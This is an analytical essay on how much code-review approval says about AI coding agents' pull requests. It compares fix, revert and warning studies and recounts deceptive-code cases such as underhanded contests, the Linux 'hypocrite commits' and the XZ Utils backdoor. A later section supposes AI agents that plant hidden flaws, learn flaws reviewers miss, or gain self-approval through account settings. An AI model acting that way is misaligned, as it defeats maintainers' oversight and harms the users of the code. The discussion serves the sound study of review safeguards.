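Two studies from September 2026 followed agents' merged pull requests from the AIDev dataset and seem to disagree about how those pull requests compare with people's. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for follow-up fixes in projects with at least 500 stars. They counted a later pull request as a follow-up fix if AIDev classed it as a fix, the same project merged it within 30 days, and it changed at least one of the same files as the original. They ignored files that change in nearly every pull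 request, such as changelogs.

This search found a possible fix for 22.9% of agents' merges. But two patches can change the same file for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also checked whether the later patch repaired the specific change the earlier one made. They labelled 50 pairs by hand and had a language model label the rest. When one researcher checked a new sample, 54 of the 60 fixes the model had identified were genuine.

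Of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of history, 203 (4.5%) had a verified fix, or about 4.1% after adjusting for the model's false positives. The researchers compared agents with people over a shorter period that covered both, and found verified fixes for 3.68% of agents' merges (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

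*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts over 90 days. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file that the request changed most, collected the later commits (saved sets of changes) to that file, and flagged any whose message indicated a revert. The revert rate was 11.5% for people's pull requests, 6.1% for Codex's and 14.5% for Devin's. The rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people.

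| Author | Verified fix within 30 days | Flagged revert within 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| People | Not comparable | 11.5% |

The table omits people's rate of verified fixes because that rate comes from the shorter period. The middle column's rates for Cursor and Claude Code are based on only 153 and 63 merges.

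Codex has the highest rate of fixes and the lowest rate of reverts. Both can be true because a patch that someone repairs usually stays in the project. An agent whose mistakes are small and easy to correct could have many follow-up fixes and few reverts.

Kraishan's method for counting reverts also flags commits that undo somebody else's change to the same file, and it misses patches that developers remove by hand without mentioning a revert. Many of the flagged commits probably undid something other than the pull request in question. It would be surprising if developers had undone 11.5% of people's patches when only 2.34% had a verified fix, even allowing for the longer window and for fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues missed.

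The comparison with people also draws on different sets of projects. Kraishan took human-authored pull requests only from 810 projects that also had agent-authored ones, but took ag
-authored pull requests from all projects. Those 810 projects had 9,750 agent-authored pull requests, so at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex merges came from other projects. A developer working alone on a small project may correct a problem without formally reverting the code, which would lower Codex's revert rate even if its code were no better.

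The two studies may agree about Devin. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a shared period that ended on 28 June 2025, so only merges up to late May had a full 30 days of history. Those included four merges from Cursor and about two weeks of merges from Codex, which OpenAI released in mid-May. None of Copilot's merges in that group had a verified fix. Devin therefore probably accounts for much of the higher fix rate, and it is also the only agent with significantly more reverts than people in Kraishan's data.

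### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Four measures available at merge time would have given reviewers little warning of which agents' patches would later need a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared how long each pull request was under review, how many commits it contained, how much the code changed after the first submission, and how many review items it received. Overall, these barely differed between patches that later had a verified fix and those that didn't, though the patches with later fixes had spent slightly less time under review and had slightly fewer review items.

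The result changed when the researchers compared patches within the same project and adjusted for the number of files. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. An agent that needs many attempts to get a patch accepted may be working on a difficult task or may have misunderstood it, so a maintainer might reasonably review the patch again after a long series of corrections.

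Within a project, pull requests with more review items were more likely to need a fix, the reverse of the overall pattern. Reviewers presumably comment more on patches that are difficult or already look doubtful. A long discussion therefore doesn't show that a patch is safe, though the same patches might have turned out worse without it.

Some project-level evidence suggests that review helps. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. The maintenance burden of agents' code was about 6% higher on average for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests a project merged without review. Projects that skip review may be less careful in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to review.

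### Code that developers change later

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines written by agents and people in 2,794 merged pull requests to see how long they lasted. By the end of 2025, 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the people's had been changed or deleted. These percentages give each pull request equal weight, so that a few enormous ones don't dominate. At any given time, an agent's line was 17% less likely to change than a person's line in the same project.

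The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex, and it wasn't statistically significant when every line counted equally. It was also absent in the first two weeks after merging. Still, the results count against the idea that projects merge agents' code quickly and soon have to replace it.

Whether code is later changed doesn't establish whether it was correct. A company might rewrite a correct overtime calculation because the law has changed, or leave a faulty one untouched for years because nobody has noticed the fault. Researchers therefore also try to work out why programmers made each change, usually from the message they wrote with it.

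Studies conflict on whether agents' code needs more correction than people's after it is accepted. Xia and Miller found that lines written by agents and by people changed at similar rates overall, but that agents' lines had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' lines and 32.5% of those that changed people's, a difference too small to matter much.

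The way researchers sort the messages may explain part of this. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared several methods with 618 commits they had labelled by hand. Keyword rules agreed poorly with the human labels, partly because they counted almost any message containing a word like "fix" as a bug fix, even when the commit only tidied the code's style. Language models agreed with the human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. After correcting for the models' errors, the researchers estimated that roughly 24% of the commits that changed code fixed a defect, whether the code came from Copilot and similar agents, from Devin or from people.

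This doesn't show that Xia and Miller were wrong. They sorted commits with rules and used a language model for unclear cases, and their method agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 100 commits. They also studied different projects over a different period, including more recent agents. But when Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on how they sorted the commits.

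Statistical choices can matter just as much. Rahman and colleagues made 22 comparisons between Devin's code and people's code across projects. When they treated every line as independent, Devin's code seemed to change significantly sooner in 15 of them. Only three still showed this after they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

Two other studies traced bug fixes back to the code that had caused the bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain a commit that introduced a bug. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) uses a much larger census to identify who had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that last change only a third as often as its share of commits would predict.

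The census counted only bugs that people fixed, which could explain some of this. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, agents made 69.6% of the verified fixes to their own merges. If agents do most of the repairs to their own code, counting only human repairs will make that code look more reliable than it is.

### Warnings that remain in merged code

Instead of waiting for someone to find a problem, researchers can use static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it and report patterns that often cause trouble. A warning doesn't confirm a defect, because it may be a false alarm or may correctly identify something harmless, such as a variable the program never uses.

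In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran these tools on 302,579 commits that carried the mark of an AI coding assistant, comparing the code before and after each one. They found 484,366 new warnings. About 89% were for code smells, which make code harder to understand or maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Another 6.0% concerned correctness and 4.7% security. Of the warnings they could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the project.

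Two of the researchers checked 99 of the warnings by hand and judged 85.9% to be real issues, meaning that the tool was right about the code. For most warnings, that doesn't show that the program malfunctions. The researchers also didn't compare the AI-written code with human-written code, so we can't tell whether people would have left fewer warnings.

Older warnings survived about as often as newer ones, at 22.8% for those more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. Steady cleanup would have left a smaller share of the older warnings. The older commits may have come from different projects and tools, but the figures fit a pattern in which developers deal with many warnings early and leave the rest indefinitely.

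The 22.7% may be too low for merged code. Liu and colleagues collected commits from every branch of a project, including working copies that may never have been merged into the main program. A warning in an abandoned branch wouldn't appear in the latest version, so it would look resolved.

A warning can also disappear from merged code without anyone fixing the problem. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 100 cases in which agents had removed especially many warnings. The most common reason was that the agent had deleted code, which might have been useless or a safeguard. In other cases the agent had moved the code elsewhere with the problem still in it.

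The study focused mainly on refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Projects merged 322 of the 438 refactoring pull requests. Of the 239 merged ones with usable results from a general code checker, 129 (54%) added at least one new warning, although 73 of these also removed old ones. Most of the new warnings were about things like long lines and missing documentation. A separate security checker found new warnings in 4.7% of the files, mainly for risky coding habits rather than serious vulnerabilities. Maintainers who merged these patches may have seen the warnings and sensibly decided that they didn't matter.

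Security-related patches are a harder test, because their reviewers have an obvious reason to look for security problems. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) scanned 675 of these patches and found that 104 added at least one security warning. The totals below are sums of their figures for each agent.

| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new security warning |
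| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

Of the pull requests they had decided on, projects merged 64% of those with a warning and 61% of those without. If every patch with a warning were flawed and every other patch were sound, m would be 0.64 and a would be 0.61, and we could not use acceptance to tell whether a patch was flawed.

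That assumption is too strong, because nobody confirmed that the warnings were vulnerabilities. Reviewers might have caught most of the real ones and ignored the false alarms, which would make their decisions much more informative than these figures suggest. Many of the rejections also had causes unrelated to security, such as inactivity. Still, the figures show that merge decisions did very little to filter out patches with warnings, even though a project could have run the same kind of scan automatically. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) similarly concludes, from 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, that acceptance was not a reliable guide to the quality problems a later scan found.

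### Why later fixes undercount hidden flaws

For a flaw to show up as a follow-up fix, someone has to run into it, trace it to its source and repair it in a way that researchers can recognize. Any of these steps can fail. If the project merged the earlier payroll patch in July and the patch miscalculates overtime on a December holiday, the error may go unnoticed for the first 30 days. Even a flaw that crashes a program can last longer than that. Liu and colleagues describe a patch by Devin in the open-source project Firecrawl that used an undefined variable, which the maintainer fixed after 42 days.

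Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' method also misses fixes made in a different file and fixes that developers include in a larger change. Some flaws, such as duplicated code that still works in both places, never lead to a fix at all. This is also why the slight fall in the share of reverts that He and colleagues found was weak evidence of quality.

We can correct for this if we know how much a study misses. Let d be the share of flawed patches for which someone makes a fix within the window and the researchers identify it. Then

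true rate = observed rate / d

Nobody has measured d for agents' merges, so the values in this table are assumed.

| Assumed d | Share of agents' merges with a flaw, if 4.5% had a verified fix |
| --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 4.5% |
| 0.50 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 18% |
| 0.10 | 45% |

Using the 4.1% figure, which accounts for false positives, gives a rate of about 8% at d = 0.50. All these figures estimate the share of accepted patches that are flawed, not miss rates.

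Half of the verified fixes came within the first week. This could mean that developers find most flaws quickly, so that d is fairly high, or that they quickly find the obvious flaws and then stop looking. A different method can also give a much higher rate. Kononenko and colleagues estimated that 54% of Mozilla's reviews had missed a bug, which is 12 times the rate for agents' merges, though their estimate is probably too high and concerns human-written code.

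The comparison between agents and people is reliable only if the search found the same share of fixes for both, and there is reason to doubt that it did. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes among the pull requests in AIDev, which contains only a sample of people's pull requests, so they would have missed fixes that people wrote outside that sample. People made 89.1% of the verified fixes to people's merges but only 27.4% of those to agents' merges, so the missing fixes would lower the measured fix rate more for people's merges than for agents'.

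If AIDev contained only half of the relevant fixes that people wrote (again an assumed figure), adding the other half would raise the agents' rate from 3.68% to roughly 4.7% and the people's rate from 2.34% to roughly 4.4%, almost closing the gap. Using the same search for both groups, as the researchers did, doesn't correct for these missing fixes.

The value of d also depends on the kind of flaw. It should be high for a mistake that stops a program from starting and low for one that slightly underpays a few employees each year. Follow-up fixes are therefore mostly evidence of obvious flaws, which an automated test or an attentive reviewer would have been most likely to catch before the merge.

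## What is approval worth when the author is trying to hide a flaw?

Follow-up fixes mostly reveal obvious flaws. Both the reviewer and the people who later use the program may miss a flaw that was planted to deceive. Nobody has measured how often reviewers miss deceptive patches in ordinary projects, because nobody knows how many have been merged. The available evidence involves only human authors, and it comes from programming contests, exercises with voting software, an experiment on Linux developers that the researchers later retracted, and one real attack.

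### Contests for innocent-looking code

In October 2004, a few weeks before a US presidential election, Daniel Horn announced a contest for dishonest vote-counting programs. In *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*, Horn (2004) mentioned the scandals over electronic voting and asked for code that "appears correct but does the wrong thing when counting votes". The rules in *The Obfuscated V contest* required the miscount to favor a candidate. On election day, judges would read the entries and run the one that looked most correct. That entry would win if it miscounted, and otherwise the judges would move on to the next.

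A year later Scott Craver, a computer security expert at Binghamton University, started the Underhanded C Contest for programs in C, a widely used programming language. It ran from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015. The first announcement, reprinted in Shostack + Friends' *2005 Underhanded C Contest* (2005), credited Horn's contest as the inspiration and asked for code "as readable, clear, innocent and straightforward as possible" that did "something subtly evil". Each contest set an ordinary task and specified how the program should secretly fail at it. In 2015, Craver worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, on a task about checking warheads under a disarmament agreement. Other organizers later held similar contests for the languages Rust and Solidity.

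The flaw in an entry had to escape notice in a close reading, and look like an honest mistake if a reader did find it. In code review, a reviewer who catches such a flaw will probably reject the patch or ask for a correction, but has no particular reason to distrust the author, who can submit something else later.

The winning entries show that deceptive code can look innocent even to a skilled reader who is looking for the deception. *Re: Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (Krstić, 2008) quotes Jerry Leichter's recollection of the winning entry in a vote-counting contest like Horn's. Leichter knew that the program contained a hidden fault and felt he was "pretty good at analyzing code", but he "missed it completely".

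We can't get a miss rate from the winners, though, because the judges chose them for looking innocent. Suppose each of N entries has an independent chance q of fooling a particular judge. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 - (1 - q)^N

Underhanded C Contest's *The 2013 Challenge* mentions more than 40 submissions that year. If a judge would catch 95% of entries (q = 0.05), there is still an 87% chance that at least one of 40 gets past. A contest can therefore produce an impressive winner almost every year even if reviewers catch nearly everything. The same formula applies to a persistent author on a real project. If reviewers miss 10% of that author's flawed patches, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

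The judges' knowledge has the opposite effect. They knew the entries were meant to deceive, so they presumably searched harder than a maintainer normally would. The 2013 organizers also said that judging was a lot of work partly because some entrants gave no hints about their bugs, which implies that others did. A judge who has read a hint is rating how innocent the flaw looks, not testing whether a reviewer would find it.

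A contest also lacks honest code for comparison, so we can't tell a perceptive judge from one who suspects every program. To tell them apart, the organizers would have had to mix in honest programs without telling the judges which were which.

### Voting software with planted bugs

In 2007, Ka-Ping Yee had experts review Pvote, a program for voting machines, as part of research with David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley. Wagner later described the exercise in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013). Yee and Wagner had made the program as secure and easy to verify as they could. They then added a bug to a copy, choosing one that would not be caught by the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast some ballots and check the totals.

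The reviewers had far more help than most people who review a pull request. Yee and Wagner told them that a marked region of about 100 lines contained at least one bug. They also supplied the program's design principles and a detailed written argument for why the original was secure. The reviewers could ask questions, though Yee warned them to treat the authors as adversaries who might lie. To save time, the authors promised to be truthful about facts the reviewers could check themselves, such as how the programming language works.

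Wagner's account invited readers to try the puzzle and doesn't report how many of the reviewers found the bug. In an exercise like this, a miss under such favorable conditions would be strong evidence that the flaw was hard to see, but a success would tell us much less about ordinary review, where nobody marks the right 100 lines.

Wagner also pointed out that he and Yee designed Pvote to be secure and added the flaw as an afterthought, whereas a contest entrant can design the whole program around its flaw. The Pvote exercise is therefore closer to a single bad patch in a well-maintained project than to a whole program written by a dishonest author.

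Another exercise did produce some counts. Pairs of students in a graduate computer security course each spent two weeks adding malicious changes to a voting program of about 2,000 lines. Each pair then had a week to search the altered programs of two other pairs. The students knew the original program well but had to rely on memory, because they were not allowed to compare it directly with the altered versions.

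Both pairs searching a program found about two-thirds of the malicious changes, and only one change was found by neither pair. Depending on how we read the two-thirds figure, a single pair missed between a sixth and a third. If students always refused a program in which they found something, and otherwise treated the program as they would a sound one, one pair's approval would cut the odds of a malicious change by 67% to 83%. That reduction is at least as large as the one for the SQL injection flaw in Braz and colleagues' experiment, and much larger than the one for the unchecked negative number.

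These students also had advantages that most reviewers lack. They knew that someone had tampered with the code, and the code was short, clean and familiar. But they weren't professional auditors, and they had other work that week. Some found a change but misjudged what it did. In practice, a reviewer who notices something odd but thinks it harmless may still approve the patch.

### The Linux experiment

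Researchers at the University of Minnesota ran a more realistic test in August 2020. Using false names, they sent deliberately flawed patches to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to see whether anyone would notice. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wrote the resulting paper, which called the patches "hypocrite commits".

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, later went through the patches one at a time. The table summarizes what he reported in *Trust and the Linux development model* (Greg KH, 2024).

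| Patch | What the researchers intended | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A flaw | The change was in fact valid, and maintainers accepted it |
| 2 | A flaw | The maintainer rejected it at once |
| 3 | A flaw | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and offered solutions, which the sender ignored |
| 4 | A flaw | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and offered solutions, and the sender apologized |
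| 5 | A genuine fix | Developers ignored it because the author's name was invalid |

Accounts differ on whether the first patch, which maintainers accepted, was flawed. Wu and Lu's paper described it as flawed, which would mean that maintainers had accepted one of four deliberate flaws. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which includes kernel developers, examined the patch and concluded that the sender had misunderstood the code and accidentally written a correct change. The university agreed in its reply to the board that the patch was valid. Developers still removed it later because it had come from a false identity. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported the board's conclusion that none of the deliberately flawed code reached the main kernel.

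So the miss rate was one in four according to the paper and zero in three according to the board. The board's count is more credible, because the university accepted it and had no obvious reason to admit that its researchers had failed to write a bug. But three patches are too few to establish much. If maintainers missed half of all such flaws, they would still stop three in a row one time in eight. Greg KH also described the second patch as a duplicate attempt at a fix, so the maintainer may have rejected it without noticing the planted flaw.

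Greg KH concluded from the episode both that "our development model works" and that "we got lucky". There is some support for both conclusions. Two maintainers recognized bad patches on their technical merits and kept the flaws out, without any warning that someone was testing them. But they tried to help the submitter as they would an honest beginner, and nothing in their replies suggests that they had recognized an attempt to deceive them. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) wrote that someone who did the same thing and never published a paper about it would probably never be spotted.

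### Objections to testing reviewers without consent

The experiment drew complaints before most kernel developers had heard of it. In December 2020, the researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis and others wrote to the IEEE conference due to publish the paper, questioning its ethics. According to Greg KH, the experiment had neither the developers' consent nor an ethics review in advance. The university's ethics board appears to have exempted it afterward, on the grounds that it wasn't research on human subjects. The researchers retracted the paper in April 2021, shortly before the conference would have revoked it, and the IEEE later said the work had violated its ethical guidelines.

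In the discussion on LWN, one of the researchers who had raised the original concern argued that wasted time counts as harm and that deceiving people makes an experiment worse. On this view, such research needs either informed consent or, in rare cases, close supervision by an independent committee. Another reader thought the outrage was overdone, because companies send their own employees fake phishing emails to see who clicks and nobody compares that to secretly drugging people. Others replied that someone senior authorizes those tests and that employees have usually agreed to terms that allow them.

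The researchers later accepted the objection about consent. In an apology quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, they regretted using the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission". The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed".

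The kernel's guidelines for researchers now let people study public records freely but require developers to opt in to any active experiment on their behavior. That seems right, but it makes it harder to measure how often reviewers miss deceptive patches. Reviewers who have just agreed to a test will probably look harder, as the contest judges did. Asking for consent months ahead, without saying when the test will happen, might reduce the problem, though only among reviewers willing to take part.

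### The audit of earlier patches

In April 2021, more poor-quality patches arrived from the university. Greg KH suspected another experiment and told developers to reject the university's submissions. The Technical Advisory Board then organized a review of everything its researchers had contributed, with help from more than 80 developers. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives board member Kees Cook's summary of the results.

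| Finding | Commits |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect but already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

Maintainers had accepted all of these commits, and 64 of them (about 15%) turned out to be flawed. Greg KH put the figure at about 20%, which doesn't match the counts even if we leave out the last three categories. As far as anyone has established, these flaws were mistakes, so they don't show how often reviewers miss deception. They also don't show how often reviewers miss flaws in general, because the audit didn't cover flawed patches that maintainers had refused.

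The audit does help estimate how many flaws in accepted code are later fixed. Of the 64 flawed commits, developers had already repaired 25, or 39%. The other 39 commits remained flawed until somebody had a reason to read the code again. If the auditors overlooked further flaws that nobody had fixed, the true share is lower than 39%. The share could be higher in other code, since almost all of the university's patches dealt with errors in obscure device drivers, and few people would run into those errors.

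Greg KH described the university's patches as very poor in quality, but nobody audited 435 patches from another contributor with the same suspicion for comparison. Fixes are common throughout the kernel. By Greg KH's count, 17% of its commits in 2021 (13,587 of 79,662) were tagged as fixes for earlier commits.

An audit of one author's work also depends on knowing what that author wrote. The university pointed out in its statement that the board had missed an email address from which a visiting student had sent four patches. Developers had rejected all four, so the omission did no harm, but the university had to volunteer the information. A project re-examining all of an AI agent's contributions would have the same difficulty finding code that wasn't labeled as the agent's.

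### XZ Utils and the power to skip review

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression programs included in many Linux systems. In early 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on certain Linux systems without logging in. Programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes it as apparently the first serious known attack of this kind on widely used open-source software.

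Jia Tan's first patches, starting in October 2021, were useful and, even in hindsight, harmless. Lasse Collin, the project's longtime unpaid maintainer, began merging them in early 2022. Over the next few months, people whose email addresses appear nowhere else online complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. Russ Cox thinks these people were probably fake. Collin replied that the project was a hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. By late June he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

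By the end of 2022, Jia Tan was merging changes directly. According to The Intercept (2024), a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. Jia Tan merged the backdoor on 23 February 2024. XZ Utils is therefore a poor example of a reviewer reading malicious code and failing to notice. The earlier approvals were probably correct judgments of the patches, and an honest volunteer might have built the same record. But the approvals helped Jia Tan reach a position where later patches needed no approval.

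Collin may have reviewed two smaller changes that Russ Cox connects with the attack. One was submitted under another name in June 2023 and could have been an innocent improvement by itself, so accepting it wasn't necessarily a mistake. The other contained a small error that weakened a security feature. The project's records list Collin as having added that change. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the error but allows that someone may have forged the entry.

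The backdoor reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux distributions. In early March, an automated checking tool began reporting errors caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan responded with a supposed fix and later a new version, and the release continued to spread. Distributors had little reason to doubt a maintainer who answered bug reports promptly.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the attack at the end of March, about five weeks after the backdoor went in. *XZ Utils Backdoor*, from bad.technology, describes the discovery as an accidental result of another investigation. Freund had started investigating because logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, a delay that a less curious engineer might have put up with.

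Freund's quick discovery of the XZ Utils backdoor may not be typical. We only know about the attacks that someone has found, so we can't tell how many similar ones, if any, have gone undetected.

### What carries over to AI authors

The people in these cases meant to deceive, but a serious flaw in an AI-written patch isn't evidence that the AI meant to. The Minnesota affair shows how easily reviewers can misjudge intent even when the author is a person. The patch that provoked the ban in April 2021 came from an experimental program that another developer at the university was using to find bugs. Destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes LWN's explanation that kernel developers took the patch for a continuation of the deliberate campaign, and that the argument was well under way before they learned otherwise.

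One developer reported that three of four accepted patches by the same person added security holes, which seemed sinister at the time. In a letter quoted by LWN, the researchers insisted that 190 other patches under suspicion were unrelated to the experiment and correct as far as they could tell. In *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), the kernel developer Pavel Machek asked whether the community owed the university an apology too. Cook agreed that an earlier message should have separated the intentional flaws from the accidental ones more clearly. If experienced developers could mistake a tool's faulty patch for an attack, reviewers can make the same mistake with a coding agent's ordinary errors.

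The difficulty of reading the code does carry over to AI-written code. A reviewer sees the same lines whether a contest entrant, an attacker or a language model wrote them, so the winning entries still prove that code can be wrong in ways a skilled reader won't see. The students' rates don't carry over, because they depend on what those students chose to plant, and nobody knows whether an AI system that did set out to deceive would produce flaws that were easier or harder to find.

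Code could also come to look more innocent than it is without anyone intending it. Contest judges reward entries that look correct, and a company that trained an agent on reviewers' approvals would likewise reward it for every approved patch, including those with flaws the reviewers missed. Such training would favor flaws that reviewers don't notice, and so raise the miss rate as deliberate concealment does. These cases can't show how much this happens in practice.

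Projects' protections against dishonest people may work less well with AI authors. Greg KH described trust among kernel developers as confidence that "you will be there to fix it when you get it wrong". That kind of trust works for honest mistakes, and since very few contributors are dishonest, most projects manage even if their reviewers are poor at spotting deception.

We can't assume that deception is as rare in a new AI system as it is among human volunteers, because nobody has a comparable history for the system. Volunteers also decide separately whether to be honest, whereas a single model's tendencies can affect all of its patches. If the model had a tendency to deceive, many projects could receive flawed patches at about the same time.

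Reviewers can question an agent about its code, much as Yee's reviewers could question Pvote's developers. Yee's reviewers could rely on answers they were able to check independently, but had to treat any other answer as the word of a possible adversary. That rule seems sensible here too. An agent's explanation of why its patch is safe should be treated the same way until someone has tested it, even if there is no reason to suspect deceit.

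The most practical difference between Jia Tan and an AI system may be how they get access. Jia Tan spent 14 months submitting patches before merging changes directly. At Manji's startup, agents were already submitting approvals through an employee's account, and GitHub now lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number a project requires. An AI system can therefore gain some of the same power through a change of settings, without first winning over a maintainer.

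## What makes an approval more informative?

Projects can try to make approvals more informative by changing what they ask of reviewers, requiring more approvals or adding tools. This works only if the miss rate m falls relative to a, the share of sound patches that reviewers accept. Some measures instead lower p, the share of patches that are flawed before review. They improve the accepted code but don't make an approval stronger evidence.

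### Telling reviewers what to look for

The clearest experimental evidence supports giving reviewers a simple instruction. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly professional developers, to review about 160 lines of Java that let users register for a website. The code had two security flaws. After certain database errors, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

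The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group received no instructions about security. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of those groups also had to work through a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 items, some of them irrelevant to the code, and the other's had seven, all chosen to fit it.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
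| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the long checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction made a large difference, and the checklists added no statistically significant improvement. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is again an odds ratio. With both flaws and all three instructed groups combined, the detection rate was 54%, about four and a half times the 12% rate without the instruction.

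Suppose again that 20% of patches have a given flaw, and that reviewers who overlook it accept the patch as often as a sound one. Among accepted patches, the instruction would reduce the share with the logged password from 19.5% to 11.8%, and the share with MD5 from 16.5% to 8.9%.

All participants saw flawed code, so we can't tell how many sound patches the instruction would lead reviewers to reject. The study also didn't measure whether people who focused on security missed more defects of other kinds. Each person did only one review, and a reminder on every pull request might soon lose its effect.

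Attention can't make up for missing knowledge either. One participant with a checklist looked at MD5 and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". A checklist item about weak encryption helps only a reviewer who knows, or looks up, which methods are weak.

### Smaller changes and running the code

In Mozilla's records, larger changes were associated with more missed bugs, and Singh and colleagues found that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In the newest study of size, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 patches from 98 open-source projects. Each patch had a bug that people had confirmed and fixed, but the models weren't told this. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a patch's size was associated with 41% lower odds of finding the bug. The models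 were also less likely to find the bug when a patch mixed several kinds of change, such as program code, tests and settings.

These comparisons are between different patches, so they don't show that splitting a particular patch would help. Splitting it in the wrong place could even make a flaw harder to detect, because the lines that would reveal it may end up in another pull request. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for bugs that depended on something else.

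Running the code gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on what the author wrote about it. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model endorsed a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behavior, but the code didn't implement it. In another task, Claude Opus 5 built the program and showed that a file was missing from the result, a bug that other models missed. The AI reviewers spent only about 8% of their steps running code.

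Those are individual cases, and the study didn't compare reviewers who had to run the code with reviewers who couldn't. The best argument for running it may be the nine merged speed fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* that brought no significant improvement. Measuring them before merging could have revealed this. But running code tests only the cases the reviewer thinks to try, so it helps least with flaws nobody suspects.

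### Tests from someone other than the author

Tests written by someone else can catch a misunderstanding that an agent has built into both its patch and its own tests. Existing tests miss many errors. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined 14,446 patches by 39 coding agents that had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests. When other researchers strengthened those tests, 2,682 of the patches (18.6%) failed.

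An ordinary project probably couldn't match this, because the researchers derived the stronger tests from each problem's official fix, which a project reviewing a new patch doesn't have yet. Some of the tests also rejected correct patches. When Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 patches that had failed, they reclassified eight as correct. Seven of these had failed over a detail that the original request didn't specify, such as the wording of a message, and the eighth had failed a broken test.

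A set of tests therefore has its own m and a, like a reviewer. Someone who writes tests from the request, before seeing the patch, is less likely to copy the author's mistake. But if the request is ambiguous, the test writer and the author may misread it in the same way.

### Someone who can explain the change

Developers in the study by Newman and colleagues complained about authors who submit AI-written code without taking responsibility for it, leaving the reviewer to work out what it does. They rated moving work back to authors and tools before submission among the most helpful remedies. An author who reads and repairs the code before submitting it lowers p. An author who can also answer questions might lower m, but the study recorded opinions and didn't count missed flaws.

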